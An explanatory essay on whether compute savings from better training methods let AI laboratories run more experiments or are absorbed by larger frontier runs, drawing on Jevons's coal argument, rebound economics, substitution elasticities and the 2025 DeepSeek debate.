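# Jevons effects in AI research: whether compute savings relieve the experiment bottleneck or are absorbed by larger experiments

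## Experiments, compute and the limits on AI research

A Jevons effect occurs when using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who described the pattern for coal. In AI research the resource is compute, the calculations that specialised chips perform. The laboratories that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test new ideas largely by training models. The number of chips they own or rent therefore limits how many ideas they can test, and this limit is the experiment bottleneck. These laboratories keep finding methods that reach a given result with less compute, and researchers disagree about whether the savings let laboratories test more ideas or are absorbed by larger experiments.

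Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train a model of a given quality with a quarter of the compute. It can ease its compute shortage by running four times as many experiments on models of that quality with the same chips. Or it can put the saving into a more capable model and test its next ideas on more capable models too, in which case it runs no more experiments than before. The choice affects how fast AI could advance if AI systems did most of the thinking in research while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

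### Why new methods need testing

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means feeding it examples, usually text, and changing the numbers step by step so that its predictions improve. Most experiments are training runs that a laboratory carries out to learn something rather than to make a product. To test whether a different network design learns faster, a researcher trains one model with the change and one without it, using the same data and the same amount of computation, and compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. The researcher then repeats the comparison at several sizes, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in their economic study *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, note that algorithms that were good for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, might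 be bad for its much larger successor GPT-4. No theory yet predicts the results of such comparisons well enough to replace the training runs.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) uses the developers' logs to trace the computation behind Moshi, a speech model. Besides the final training, the logs include debugging runs, runs to choose the model's design and training settings, trials of ideas the team later dropped, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to measure what it contributed.

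An AI system doing research can spend most of each experiment cycle training networks and waiting for chips. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) tested network designs on a shared computing cluster. The agent edited the code in under a minute and interpreted the results in seconds. Training took from minutes to days, and the wait for free chips was often the longest part of the cycle, so faster thinking would have shortened it very little. The agent had only one or two chips per job and shared the cluster with other users, so its wait times don't show how long the queues are inside a large company.

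### How a laboratory divides its chips

A laboratory's chips have four main uses. Some run finished models (inference) for customers, and some carry out the final training runs that produce the models the laboratory releases. Others run experiments, and a growing number run AI agents that write code, launch experiments and read the results for the laboratory's own staff. Research compute is the computation used to develop models, excluding final training runs and serving customers, so it includes both the experiments and the AI agents.

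Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that three AI companies spent several times as much preparing for final training runs as on the runs themselves. This preparation includes running experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data (training material that models produce), checking which ideas work, and training models that are never released. Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis, notes that developers often call the preparatory experiments "derisking runs", because a laboratory about to commit a large share of its chips for months wants to know beforehand that the method works. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026.

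Outsiders know least about the compute used to run AI researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track this internal inference separately, since a shift of compute towards it could indicate that AI systems are taking over research work. One figure is public. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a family of models, says that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI gave no starting level, but the share must have begun at 1% or less to grow that much. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company with automated research would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

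### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls from 100 units to 25, A rises from 1 to 4. In their example, the compute needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for efficiency gains across the whole of model development. If savings this large reach a laboratory's budget, they could transform it.

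Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency (A). If A is 4, a run of 100 units has an effective compute of 400, meaning it produces the model that would have taken 400 units under the old method. Usage varies, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the term only for the research work that AI systems can do with a given stock of chips.

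Suppose the laboratory in the opening example uses 1,000 units of compute for its frontier run, its largest training run at the time, and has another 100 units for experiments. It tests ideas in near-frontier experiments, which are a set fraction of the frontier run's size. At 1%, each experiment takes 10 units, so the laboratory can run ten. The new method then raises A from 1 to 4. If the laboratory only wants a frontier model as capable as the last one, the frontier run takes 250 units, an experiment at 1% of its size takes 2.5, and the same 100 units are enough for 40 experiments. If the laboratory keeps using 1,000 units for the frontier run, the run's effective compute rises to 4,000, but an experiment at 1% of its size still takes 10 units and the laboratory can still run only ten.

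Whitfill and Wu argue that an algorithmic advance raises the effective compute of training and of research in the same proportion. If larger experiments absorb the savings, the laboratory gets a better model from its discovery, but its experiments are as scarce as before.

### Compute and cognitive labor as inputs to research

How much this scarcity slows research depends on how well thinking can make up for missing experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The form that recurs throughout this debate is

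F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ).

F is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is cognitive labor, the research thinking done by people or AI systems. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The parameter ρ determines σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ%. Compute and labor are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case the scarce input limits output.

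A careful researcher replaces some compute with thought by picking more promising experiments, designing them better and stopping the hopeless ones. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose and run experiments, gives a small example. It tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, and in a fourth setting where the model could not sit idle during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. The model's score rose with the amount of thinking across all four settings. In the setting where it produced the most tokens, it commonly wrote down numerical predictions before the results came in and listed the conditions under which it would stop a run.

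The dispute is about how far this can go. Set today's levels at K = 1 and L = 1, so that F = 1, and let L grow while K stays fixed. If ρ is negative, which is the same as σ below 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and F approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ), however much labor is added. Tom Davidson works through the consequences in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He gives the two inputs equal weight (γ = 0.5) and reads F as the pace of progress in AI software. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's pace. Progress also approaches this ceiling slowly. Ten times the cognitive labor gives 2.4 times today's pace, a hundred times gives 3.9 and a thousand times gives 4.9.

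The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ:

| ρ | σ | Highest possible pace with compute fixed (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing, and Davidson thinks it is too pessimistic for AI research. He also simplifies by treating F as the pace of progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate at which A improves is proportional to A^φ × F^λ. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. The exponent φ determines whether improvements become easier or harder to find as methods get better. If φ is below 1, proportional gains get harder to find, so progress slows at a laboratory once its F has reached its ceiling.

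### Why automated research raises the stakes

For most of the field's history, a laboratory that wanted more cognitive labor had to hire people, but it can now copy AI systems. Whitfill and Wu write the labor supply as L = H + A × K_inf/c, where H is human labor, A is efficiency relative to its starting level, K_inf is the compute available for running AI researchers, and c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the starting level. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for methods that raise A further. If this loop keeps accelerating on its own, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

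The supply of labor is already growing in this way. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and the company's researchers who use agents most heavily spend as much as $23,000 a day on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who write code faster and run more experiments, though the company expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

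Compute (K) cannot grow as quickly as cognitive labor, because chips have to be manufactured, housed and powered. Epoch AI points out that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so expanding compute production much faster would require dramatic economic changes. A laboratory could therefore have a thousand times the cognitive labor but little more compute than it started with, and that is when the ceiling compute places on research progress matters.

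Experience so far cannot show where that ceiling lies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR, which found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. With equal weights on labor and compute, and compute held fixed, doubling the pace takes about five times the cognitive labor if ρ is −0.4 and four times if ρ is 0. These figures are too close to tell apart, and compute was not fixed, since Anthropic was adding chips in the same period. The two values of ρ give very different forecasts only after labor has grown by several more factors of ten.

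The ceiling is proportional to K, so a fourfold rise in K would lift it from 5.7 to about 22.6. If a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, automated researchers can raise their own ceiling by finding better methods, but the ceiling stays at 5.7 if larger frontier runs and experiments absorb the gain.

### Two kinds of compute-saving method

Some methods reduce the compute needed for every training run. Whitfill and Wu cite the example of AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, which found improvements that cut the training time of large language models by 1%. Such an improvement raises A. Because it applies to the frontier run as much as to a small test, the laboratory can use the whole gain to train a more capable frontier model and still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments.

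Other methods let a smaller run answer the same question. If researchers learn to predict a frontier model's behavior from runs a thousandth of its size, each answer takes a thousandth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu express the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run as E = x × K_res/K_tra, where K_res is the compute for research, K_tra is the compute for training at the frontier, and x is the gain from extrapolation. A laboratory with equal compute for research and training can run one full-scale experiment, or a thousand smaller ones if it can extrapolate reliably from a thousandth of the size (x = 1,000). A rise in x increases the number of experiments even if the laboratory puts every gain in algorithmic efficiency (A) into a more capable frontier model. Rules for stopping unpromising runs early have a similar effect, since they reduce the compute per answer but not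 the compute for the frontier run.

Extrapolating from small runs works only if they are a good guide to large ones, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that better training methods have brought gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale. An improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers can miss it unless they know how the benefit grows or do a larger run.

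## When greater efficiency raises total use of a resource

### Jevons on coal

Jevons set out his argument in *The Coal Question*, an 1865 book about how long Britain's coal would last. Many of his contemporaries expected better engines and furnaces to make up for the growing scarcity of coal. Engines had plenty of room to improve, since a good steam engine of the time got only about a sixth of the possible work out of its fuel. Jevons agreed that they would improve, but he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect industry to burn less coal as a result.

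An industry's coal use equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each burns. If ironmakers learn to smelt iron with less coal, their profits rise, new capital enters the trade, the price of pig iron falls and customers buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better method saves. Jevons accepted that this might not happen within every industry, but thought that growth in one would stimulate others that also burned coal.

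Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine needed so much coal for the work it did that hardly anyone used it, so it barely affected coal consumption. In less than a century, engineers raised the work done by a bushel of coal ten- to fifteenfold, and steam engines spread to mines, waterworks and factories. The Scottish iron industry cut its coal use per ton of iron to less than a third, yet its total coal use rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

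These figures don't show how much of the growth came from saving coal. Fuel efficiency improved alongside other inventions, such as the crank and the governor, that made steam engines more useful, as Sorrell (2007) points out in *The Rebound Effect*, a review of more than 500 studies for the UK Energy Research Centre. Jevons left household coal out of his argument. He thought that if families had burned less in their open grates, most of the coal they saved would have stayed in the ground for later generations.

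### Direct, indirect and economy-wide rebound

Economists now call the lost part of an expected saving the rebound:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

*The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours, but cheaper cooling leads people to use 1 more than they otherwise would. The actual saving is 9, so the rebound is 10%. A rebound of 100% cancels the saving, and above 100% total use rises, which is called a Jevons effect or backfire.

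The saving is measured against what people would have used without the improvement, which can differ greatly from what they used before it. If a laboratory's compute use doubles in the year after it adopts a more efficient training method, the doubling could be a Jevons effect or growth that the laboratory had planned anyway.

Sorrell separates direct from indirect rebound. In direct rebound, people use more of a service because it has become cheaper, as when the owner of a fuel-efficient car drives further. Indirect rebound includes the other resulting increases in energy use. The driver may use the money saved on fuel to buy a flight, the efficient equipment takes energy to manufacture, and lower demand for fuel can reduce its price and encourage others to burn more. Economy-wide rebound is the sum of direct and indirect rebound.

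The size of a rebound therefore depends on whose use is counted. If one research team halves the compute it needs and another team takes over the idle chips, the first team uses less compute, but the laboratory's total use is unchanged.

### The elasticity rule

A simple rule determines whether efficiency raises or lowers direct use. People want coal or compute for the service it provides, such as a turning wheel or a trained model. Let R be the amount of the resource, A the efficiency with which people use it, and S = A × R the amount of service they get. If the resource costs P per unit, the service costs P/A. The price elasticity of demand for the service, ε, is the percentage by which demand grows when the price of the service falls by 1%. (Economists often write it as a negative number, but here it is positive.)

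When efficiency A (service per unit of resource) rises by 1% and the resource's price P stays fixed, the service becomes about 1% cheaper and people want about ε% more of it, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each unit of service now takes about 1% less of the resource, so total use of the resource changes by about (ε − 1)%, which is an increase only if ε is above 1. Demand for the service, S, is proportional to (P/A)^(−ε), so resource use, R = S/A, is proportional to A^(ε−1).

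For a small gain in efficiency, the rebound equals ε. Gillingham and colleagues use this to turn estimates of demand into estimates of direct rebound. If ε is 0.5, for example, greater use cancels half the expected saving. If efficiency doubles, the expected saving is 50%, but with ε at 0.5, use of the resource falls by only 29%. With ε at 1 it stays the same, and with ε at 1.5 it rises by 41%.

The rule assumes that the price of the resource stays constant and that the improvement is free and changes nothing else. Gillingham and colleagues call such an improvement a zero-cost breakthrough and contrast it with a government efficiency standard, which may make an appliance more expensive or change its size. A new training method is closer to the zero-cost case, because a laboratory that has found the method spends little to apply it.

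The resource is also rarely the whole cost of a service. Sorrell calculates that if energy makes up half the cost, doubling energy efficiency lowers the total cost by 25%. If energy makes up a tenth, the total cost falls by only 5%, and people have much less reason to use more of the service.

### What studies of energy use have found

The best evidence concerns households in rich countries. Sorrell puts the direct rebound for heating, cooling and car travel below 30%, and perhaps closer to 10% for cars. The rebound is this low partly because demand reaches a limit, since people stop heating a house once it is warm enough. Poorer households and poorer countries are further from this limit, and their rebound tends to be larger.

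Economy-wide rebound is larger and much harder to measure. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. Of these studies, 21 used simulations of a whole economy in which prices and production adjust to the efficiency gain. The results vary widely. A 5% efficiency gain across all production sectors gave a rebound of about 30% in a model of the United Kingdom and more than 130% in a model of Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to electricity exports, because Scotland sells a lot of electricity to the rest of Britain and could sell more when its costs fell.

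A few economists hold that backfire is the normal result. According to the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate, named after two energy economists of the 1980s, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would otherwise have been, as long as energy prices stay the same. Sorrell judged the postulate unproven because its theory relies on highly simplified models and the historical evidence is only suggestive. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire. *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect*, an article by the same economists, puts a plausible upper limit on total rebound at around 60%. It argues that the mechanisms that could push rebound past 100% are either too small to outweigh the original saving or lack evidence that they exist.

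The evidence against backfire is weaker for the whole economy than for households. Brockway and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 100% rebound for the United States, based on data from 1973 to 2016. Gillingham and colleagues acknowledge that economists know little about rebound through new inventions and productivity growth, which were central to Jevons's argument.

The history of lighting shows how hard it is to separate the effect of efficiency on energy use from other causes. Sorrell, citing Fouquet and Pearson, reports that lighting in the United Kingdom became about 1,000 times as efficient between 1800 and 2000, while the light each person used grew about 6,600-fold. Each person's energy use for lighting therefore rose more than sixfold. But average income grew 15-fold over the same period and lighting fuel became much cheaper, so efficiency cannot account for the whole increase.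 Sorrell considers it meaningless to ask how much energy people would have used in 2000 with the lamps of 1800, because too much else would have been different.

Sorrell thinks backfire, meaning a rebound above 100%, is most likely when a technology has many uses, when producers rather than consumers adopt it, and when it is still at an early stage. Steam engines in the nineteenth century and electric motors in the early twentieth fit this description, but home insulation does not. Compute for AI research is more like steam engines than home insulation on all three counts, so the low rebound for household heating is a poor guide to the rebound for compute. The resemblance doesn't establish that compute will backfire, however.

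### When a firm buys the resource

A laboratory does research with both compute and cognitive labor, so its demand for compute depends partly on how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the laboratory can buy unlimited amounts of both at a constant chip price and wage, and that its experiments stay the same size, so a 1% gain in efficiency makes each one about 1% cheaper. Compute makes up a share s of the laboratory's costs. The price elasticity of demand for research output, η, is the percentage by which the laboratory increases its research when research becomes 1% cheaper.

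The laboratory responds in two ways, which Sorrell calls the substitution effect and the output effect:

- **Substitution.** Experiments have become cheaper relative to labor, so the laboratory raises the ratio of experiments to labor by σ%, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. To produce the same amount of research as before, it runs (1−s)σ% more experiments and uses sσ% less labor.
- **Output.** The cost of a unit of research falls by s%, so the laboratory does sη% more research. This takes sη% more experiments and sη% more labor.

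Adding the two increases in experiments gives the Hicks–Marshall rule, which bears the names of the economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall:

ε = (1−s)σ + sη

Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research budget on compute (s = 0.6) and σ is 0.5, so that compute and labor are complements. If η is 2, the substitution effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the output effect is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so ε is 1.4. A 1% gain in efficiency raises compute use by 0.4%. If η is 0.5, the output effect is 0.3 and ε is 0.5, so the same gain lowers compute use by 0.5%.

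| σ | η | ε (with s = 0.6) | Change in compute use after a 1% efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 | +0.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | +0.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.1% |

Compute use can therefore grow with efficiency even when compute and labor are complements, and it can shrink even when they are substitutes. A laboratory may use more compute as its methods improve because it wants much more research. We can't infer σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from that growth, so we can't tell from it whether compute would hold back a laboratory with abundant AI researchers.

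Some analyses fix η at 1, so whether a Jevons effect occurs depends only on σ. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, model customers who divide their spending between goods made by people and goods made by AI. Their formula is the Hicks–Marshall rule with η = 1, so ε is above 1, and a Jevons effect occurs, only when σ is above 1. Epoch AI uses the same condition to decide whether cheaper AI would raise spending on AI compute as a share of GDP. The condition works for a share of a given total and would work for a laboratory with a fixed research budget, for which η is exactly 1, but not for one that can raise more money when its research becomes more productive.

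The ratio of compute to labor is more informative than total compute use. Under the assumptions above, a 1% gain in efficiency changes physical compute per unit of labor by σ − 1 percent, whatever the value of η. With σ = 0.5, the ratio falls by 0.5% whether total compute use rises or falls. In practice, wages and chip prices also change, so an estimate of σ has to account for them.

When inputs are complements (σ below 1), a Jevons effect also weakens as efficiency improves. Cheaper experiments take up a smaller share, s, of the laboratory's costs, so further gains do less to lower the cost of research. In the example with η = 2, ε drops to 1 once s has fallen from 60% to a third, after a ninefold gain in efficiency. By then the laboratory uses about 54% more compute than at the start, and any further gain reduces its use of compute.

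Simulations of energy use are just as sensitive to σ. Sorrell reports that raising the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs from 0.1 to 0.7 in the United Kingdom model increased the rebound from 7% to 60%. Sorrell also found that such models often rest on weak evidence about the elasticity, so a precise-looking estimate of rebound may depend mainly on the value the modeler chose.

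### When the stock of chips is fixed

So far we have assumed that the laboratory can buy any number of chips at a constant price. Now suppose that it has a fixed number and always uses all of them. Total use is then constant. Every chip-hour that a better method saves goes to some other task, so the rebound is exactly 100%.

The value of one more chip can still rise or fall, depending on ε. If efficiency rises by 1%, the same chips provide 1% more computing service. The laboratory has already taken up the best uses, so the extra service goes to less valuable ones, and the value of one more unit of service falls by 1/ε percent. Because each chip provides 1% more service, the value of one more chip changes by 1 − 1/ε percent.

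One more chip becomes about 0.3% more valuable if ε = 1.4 and 1% less valuable if ε = 0.5. The laboratory would pay more for an extra chip only if ε is above 1, which is also the condition for total use to rise. Digitopoly's 2025 column *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* likewise separates the number of AI chips in use from their value, and notes that the chips might stay valuable even if firms used fewer of them. Real laboratories fall between having a fixed number of chips and being able to buy as many as they want at a constant price, since they can get more only slowly or at a higher price.

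Research can speed up even as the value per chip rises. If the laboratory can still hire labor at a constant wage, the 1% gain in efficiency raises its research output by about 0.9% in the case with ε = 1.4, where another chip is now worth more to it, and by 0.6% in the case with ε = 0.5.

People often conflate three questions about efficiency and compute: whether total use falls, whether the laboratory uses the compute it saves, and whether the shortage of compute for experiments eases. With a fixed stock of chips, total use stays the same and the laboratory uses all the compute it saves, but the shortage may ease or persist depending on what the laboratory does with the freed chips.

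In the earlier example of a fourfold gain in training efficiency, a laboratory that trains a frontier model only as capable as its last one also frees 750 units of compute from its frontier run. If it uses these units for experiments, it can run 340. If it instead uses the gain to train a more capable model, it can still run only ten. It uses all 1,100 of its units in both cases.

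## The 2025 dispute over whether efficient models would reduce demand for compute

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with two models that performed almost as well as the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Many investors concluded that AI laboratories would need fewer chips. Some executives and economists replied that cheaper AI would lead to more spending on compute, and several cited Jevons.

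### What DeepSeek's models cost to train

DeepSeek released the first of the two models, V3, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI compared the reported chip-hours with the model's size and its 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or roughly 3 × 10^24 in all, and Epoch AI considers the reported chip-hours, if anything, high for a model of this kind. According to an essay Matthew Barnett wrote for Epoch AI, V3 performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute.

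R1, released on 20 January 2025, is V3 with additional training in reasoning. During this training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of response that led to correct ones. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this stage took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, which scored higher on six of the eleven benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both models' scores.

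Much of the commentary made these models sound cheaper than they were. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that DeepSeek had developed its new model for under $6 million, or 3–5% of what o1 reportedly cost OpenAI to develop. But that figure covers only the final training run of V3, and DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and test runs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000 figure for R1 is in addition to the cost of V3.

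DeepSeek also had many more chips than it used for V3. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. Amodei explains that companies use the other chips for research, and sometimes to train larger models that aren't ready for release. For example, DeepSeek tried its method for R1 on a 30-billion-parameter model before the full-scale training.

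American models had cost less to train than many people assumed. Amodei writes that Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars, not billions, on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That training took place 9–12 months before his essay, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the American models, which he counts as another factor of two, so he would have expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much as those models. By this reckoning, V3 was on trend at best. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, but Barnett, who has no such stake and uses a slower trend of threefold a year, doesn't consider the gain highly unusual either.

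R1's price is a poor measure of the compute it needs. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI attributes most of the gap to profit margins, which were small at DeepSeek and large at OpenAI.

### The case for lower demand

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out almost $600 billion of its market value, the biggest one-day loss in US history according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Shares in other chip companies also fell, as did those of power companies that investors had expected to profit from new data centers. By mid-afternoon Constellation Energy was down 20% and Vistra more than 25%, which suggests investors doubted whether companies would build all the data centers they had planned.

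The doubters reason that if a laboratory can train a given model with a tenth of the chips, and its rivals can copy the method, the industry needs a tenth of the chips to make the same models. Demand for training would have to grow tenfold to keep demand for chips the same. The Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* calls it questionable at best that demand for AI would grow as much as a Jevons effect requires. Under the elasticity rule, this means doubting that ε, the price elasticity of demand, is above 1.

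Investors had a second reason to sell. Share prices reflected an expectation that a few large technology companies would earn monopoly-like profits from AI, and DeepSeek's success suggested that the market would be more competitive. The fall in share prices is therefore an unreliable measure of how many chips investors expected laboratories to buy.

### Nadella's appeal to Jevons

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded on LinkedIn on the day of the sell-off. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote. "As AI gets more efficient and accessible, we will see its use skyrocket" (Fortune, 2025).

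This is a prediction about the use of AI, which can grow while the use of chips shrinks. Chip use rises only if AI use grows faster than efficiency.

The economist Shane Greenstein examined Nadella's post in an April 2025 column on Digitopoly. He pointed out that Microsoft had invested tens of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure and wanted investors to believe that the infrastructure would keep its value. He interpreted the post as a warning against being certain that chip use would fall, and agreed with that point because Jevons's reasoning allows total use to rise or fall.

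Greenstein does see one reason to expect more demand, which is that people will find more uses for a model if it becomes cheaper to run. R1 takes a lot of compute to run because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its experimental predecessor, R1-Zero, learned to produce longer and longer responses during training as its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### Amodei on training smarter models

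Amodei's argument is about training. In his invented example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 40% for $5 million or 60% for $50 million. Amodei says that every leading company regularly finds methods that improve efficiency, most of them by about 1.2-fold, some twofold and a few tenfold.

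A company could use these methods to train the same models for less money. Amodei says that companies typically spend more instead, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. He writes that "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", and that the only limit is how much money the company has.

If a company spends what it had planned and gets a better model, the rebound is exactly 100%. For a Jevons effect, it has to spend more than it had planned, and Amodei's illustration doesn't by itself show why it would. After efficiency doubles, $10 million buys a model that solves about 46% of the tasks, and $100 million buys one that solves about 66%. The extra $90 million still buys 20 percentage points, so the company gains from spending more than planned only if those points are worth more than before. They might be, since going from 46% to 66%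 could be worth more than going from 40% to 60%. Amodei believes the value at the top of the scale is very high, and suggests that a tenfold increase in spending may correspond to the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD.

Amodei knows how one leading laboratory makes these decisions, but he gives no budget data that would let readers check the claim. His essay also argues for restricting chip exports to China, and that argument is stronger if advanced AI keeps needing enormous numbers of chips.

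By contrast, he attributed the low cost of R1's reasoning training mainly to its timing. Companies had only just begun to train models this way, so they could make large gains by raising their spending from $100,000 to $1 million. He expected them to spend hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars on it.

### Barnett's argument from substitution

Barnett also expects efficiency to raise spending on compute, but he thinks Jevons's example of coal proves little about AI chips. He notes that most studies of modern energy use find no Jevons effect, and that rebound varies by market. More efficient use of water has often increased total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved drivers money.

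In Barnett's view, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and the other things people and firms buy. This is a different quantity from σ, which concerns compute and cognitive labor inside a laboratory. Suppose the price of AI halves relative to other goods. If the elasticity is 2, relative purchases of AI quadruple and relative spending on it doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, relative purchases rise by only 41% and relative spending falls by 29%.

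Barnett infers from past spending that the elasticity for AI has been above 1. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, while spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold.

He also expects AI to become a much closer substitute for human work. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of US GDP, and spending on computing hardware about 0.6%. If AI systems could do every kind of work, firms would have an incentive to spend as much on compute as they now spend on workers, a 100-fold increase even without economic growth. This part of the argument depends on a forecast of AI's future abilities, which data on current demand can't confirm.

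### The performance effect and the access effect

Barnett gives a further reason for laboratories to pay for larger training runs. It draws on a distinction by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who adapted it from earlier work by Tucker and colleagues on the efficient use of data. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer invests in training compute. Better algorithms and cheaper chips both improve f over time, with two results:

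- Under the access effect, a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021.
- Under the performance effect, a given amount of money buys higher performance, so the developers with the largest budgets can train models more capable than any before.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that existing capabilities spread to smaller developers while the largest investors stay ahead. Their basic model holds each developer's spending constant, so it doesn't predict that efficiency will raise spending. Barnett argues that it would, because a large training run becomes more lucrative when a laboratory expects more from it, which gives the laboratory more reason to pay for it. As with Amodei's example, this holds only if the additional capability is worth the additional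 cost.

According to Barnett, three of the methods in V3 have a strong performance effect. Two of them concern experts, the small sub-networks into which V3 divides most of its layers:

- Shared experts process every token. In V3, each token goes to one shared expert and to 8 of 256 specialized ones, so the model can be very large without using all its parameters each time.
- Load balancing prevents too many tokens from going to the same few experts. Earlier methods did this with a penalty during training, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the scores that determine which experts a token goes to, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones.
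- Multi-head latent attention compresses the information that the model keeps about earlier text, so it needs less memory to generate an answer.

Barnett expects these methods to keep working in models larger than any yet trained, so a laboratory with a very large budget would gain from them too.

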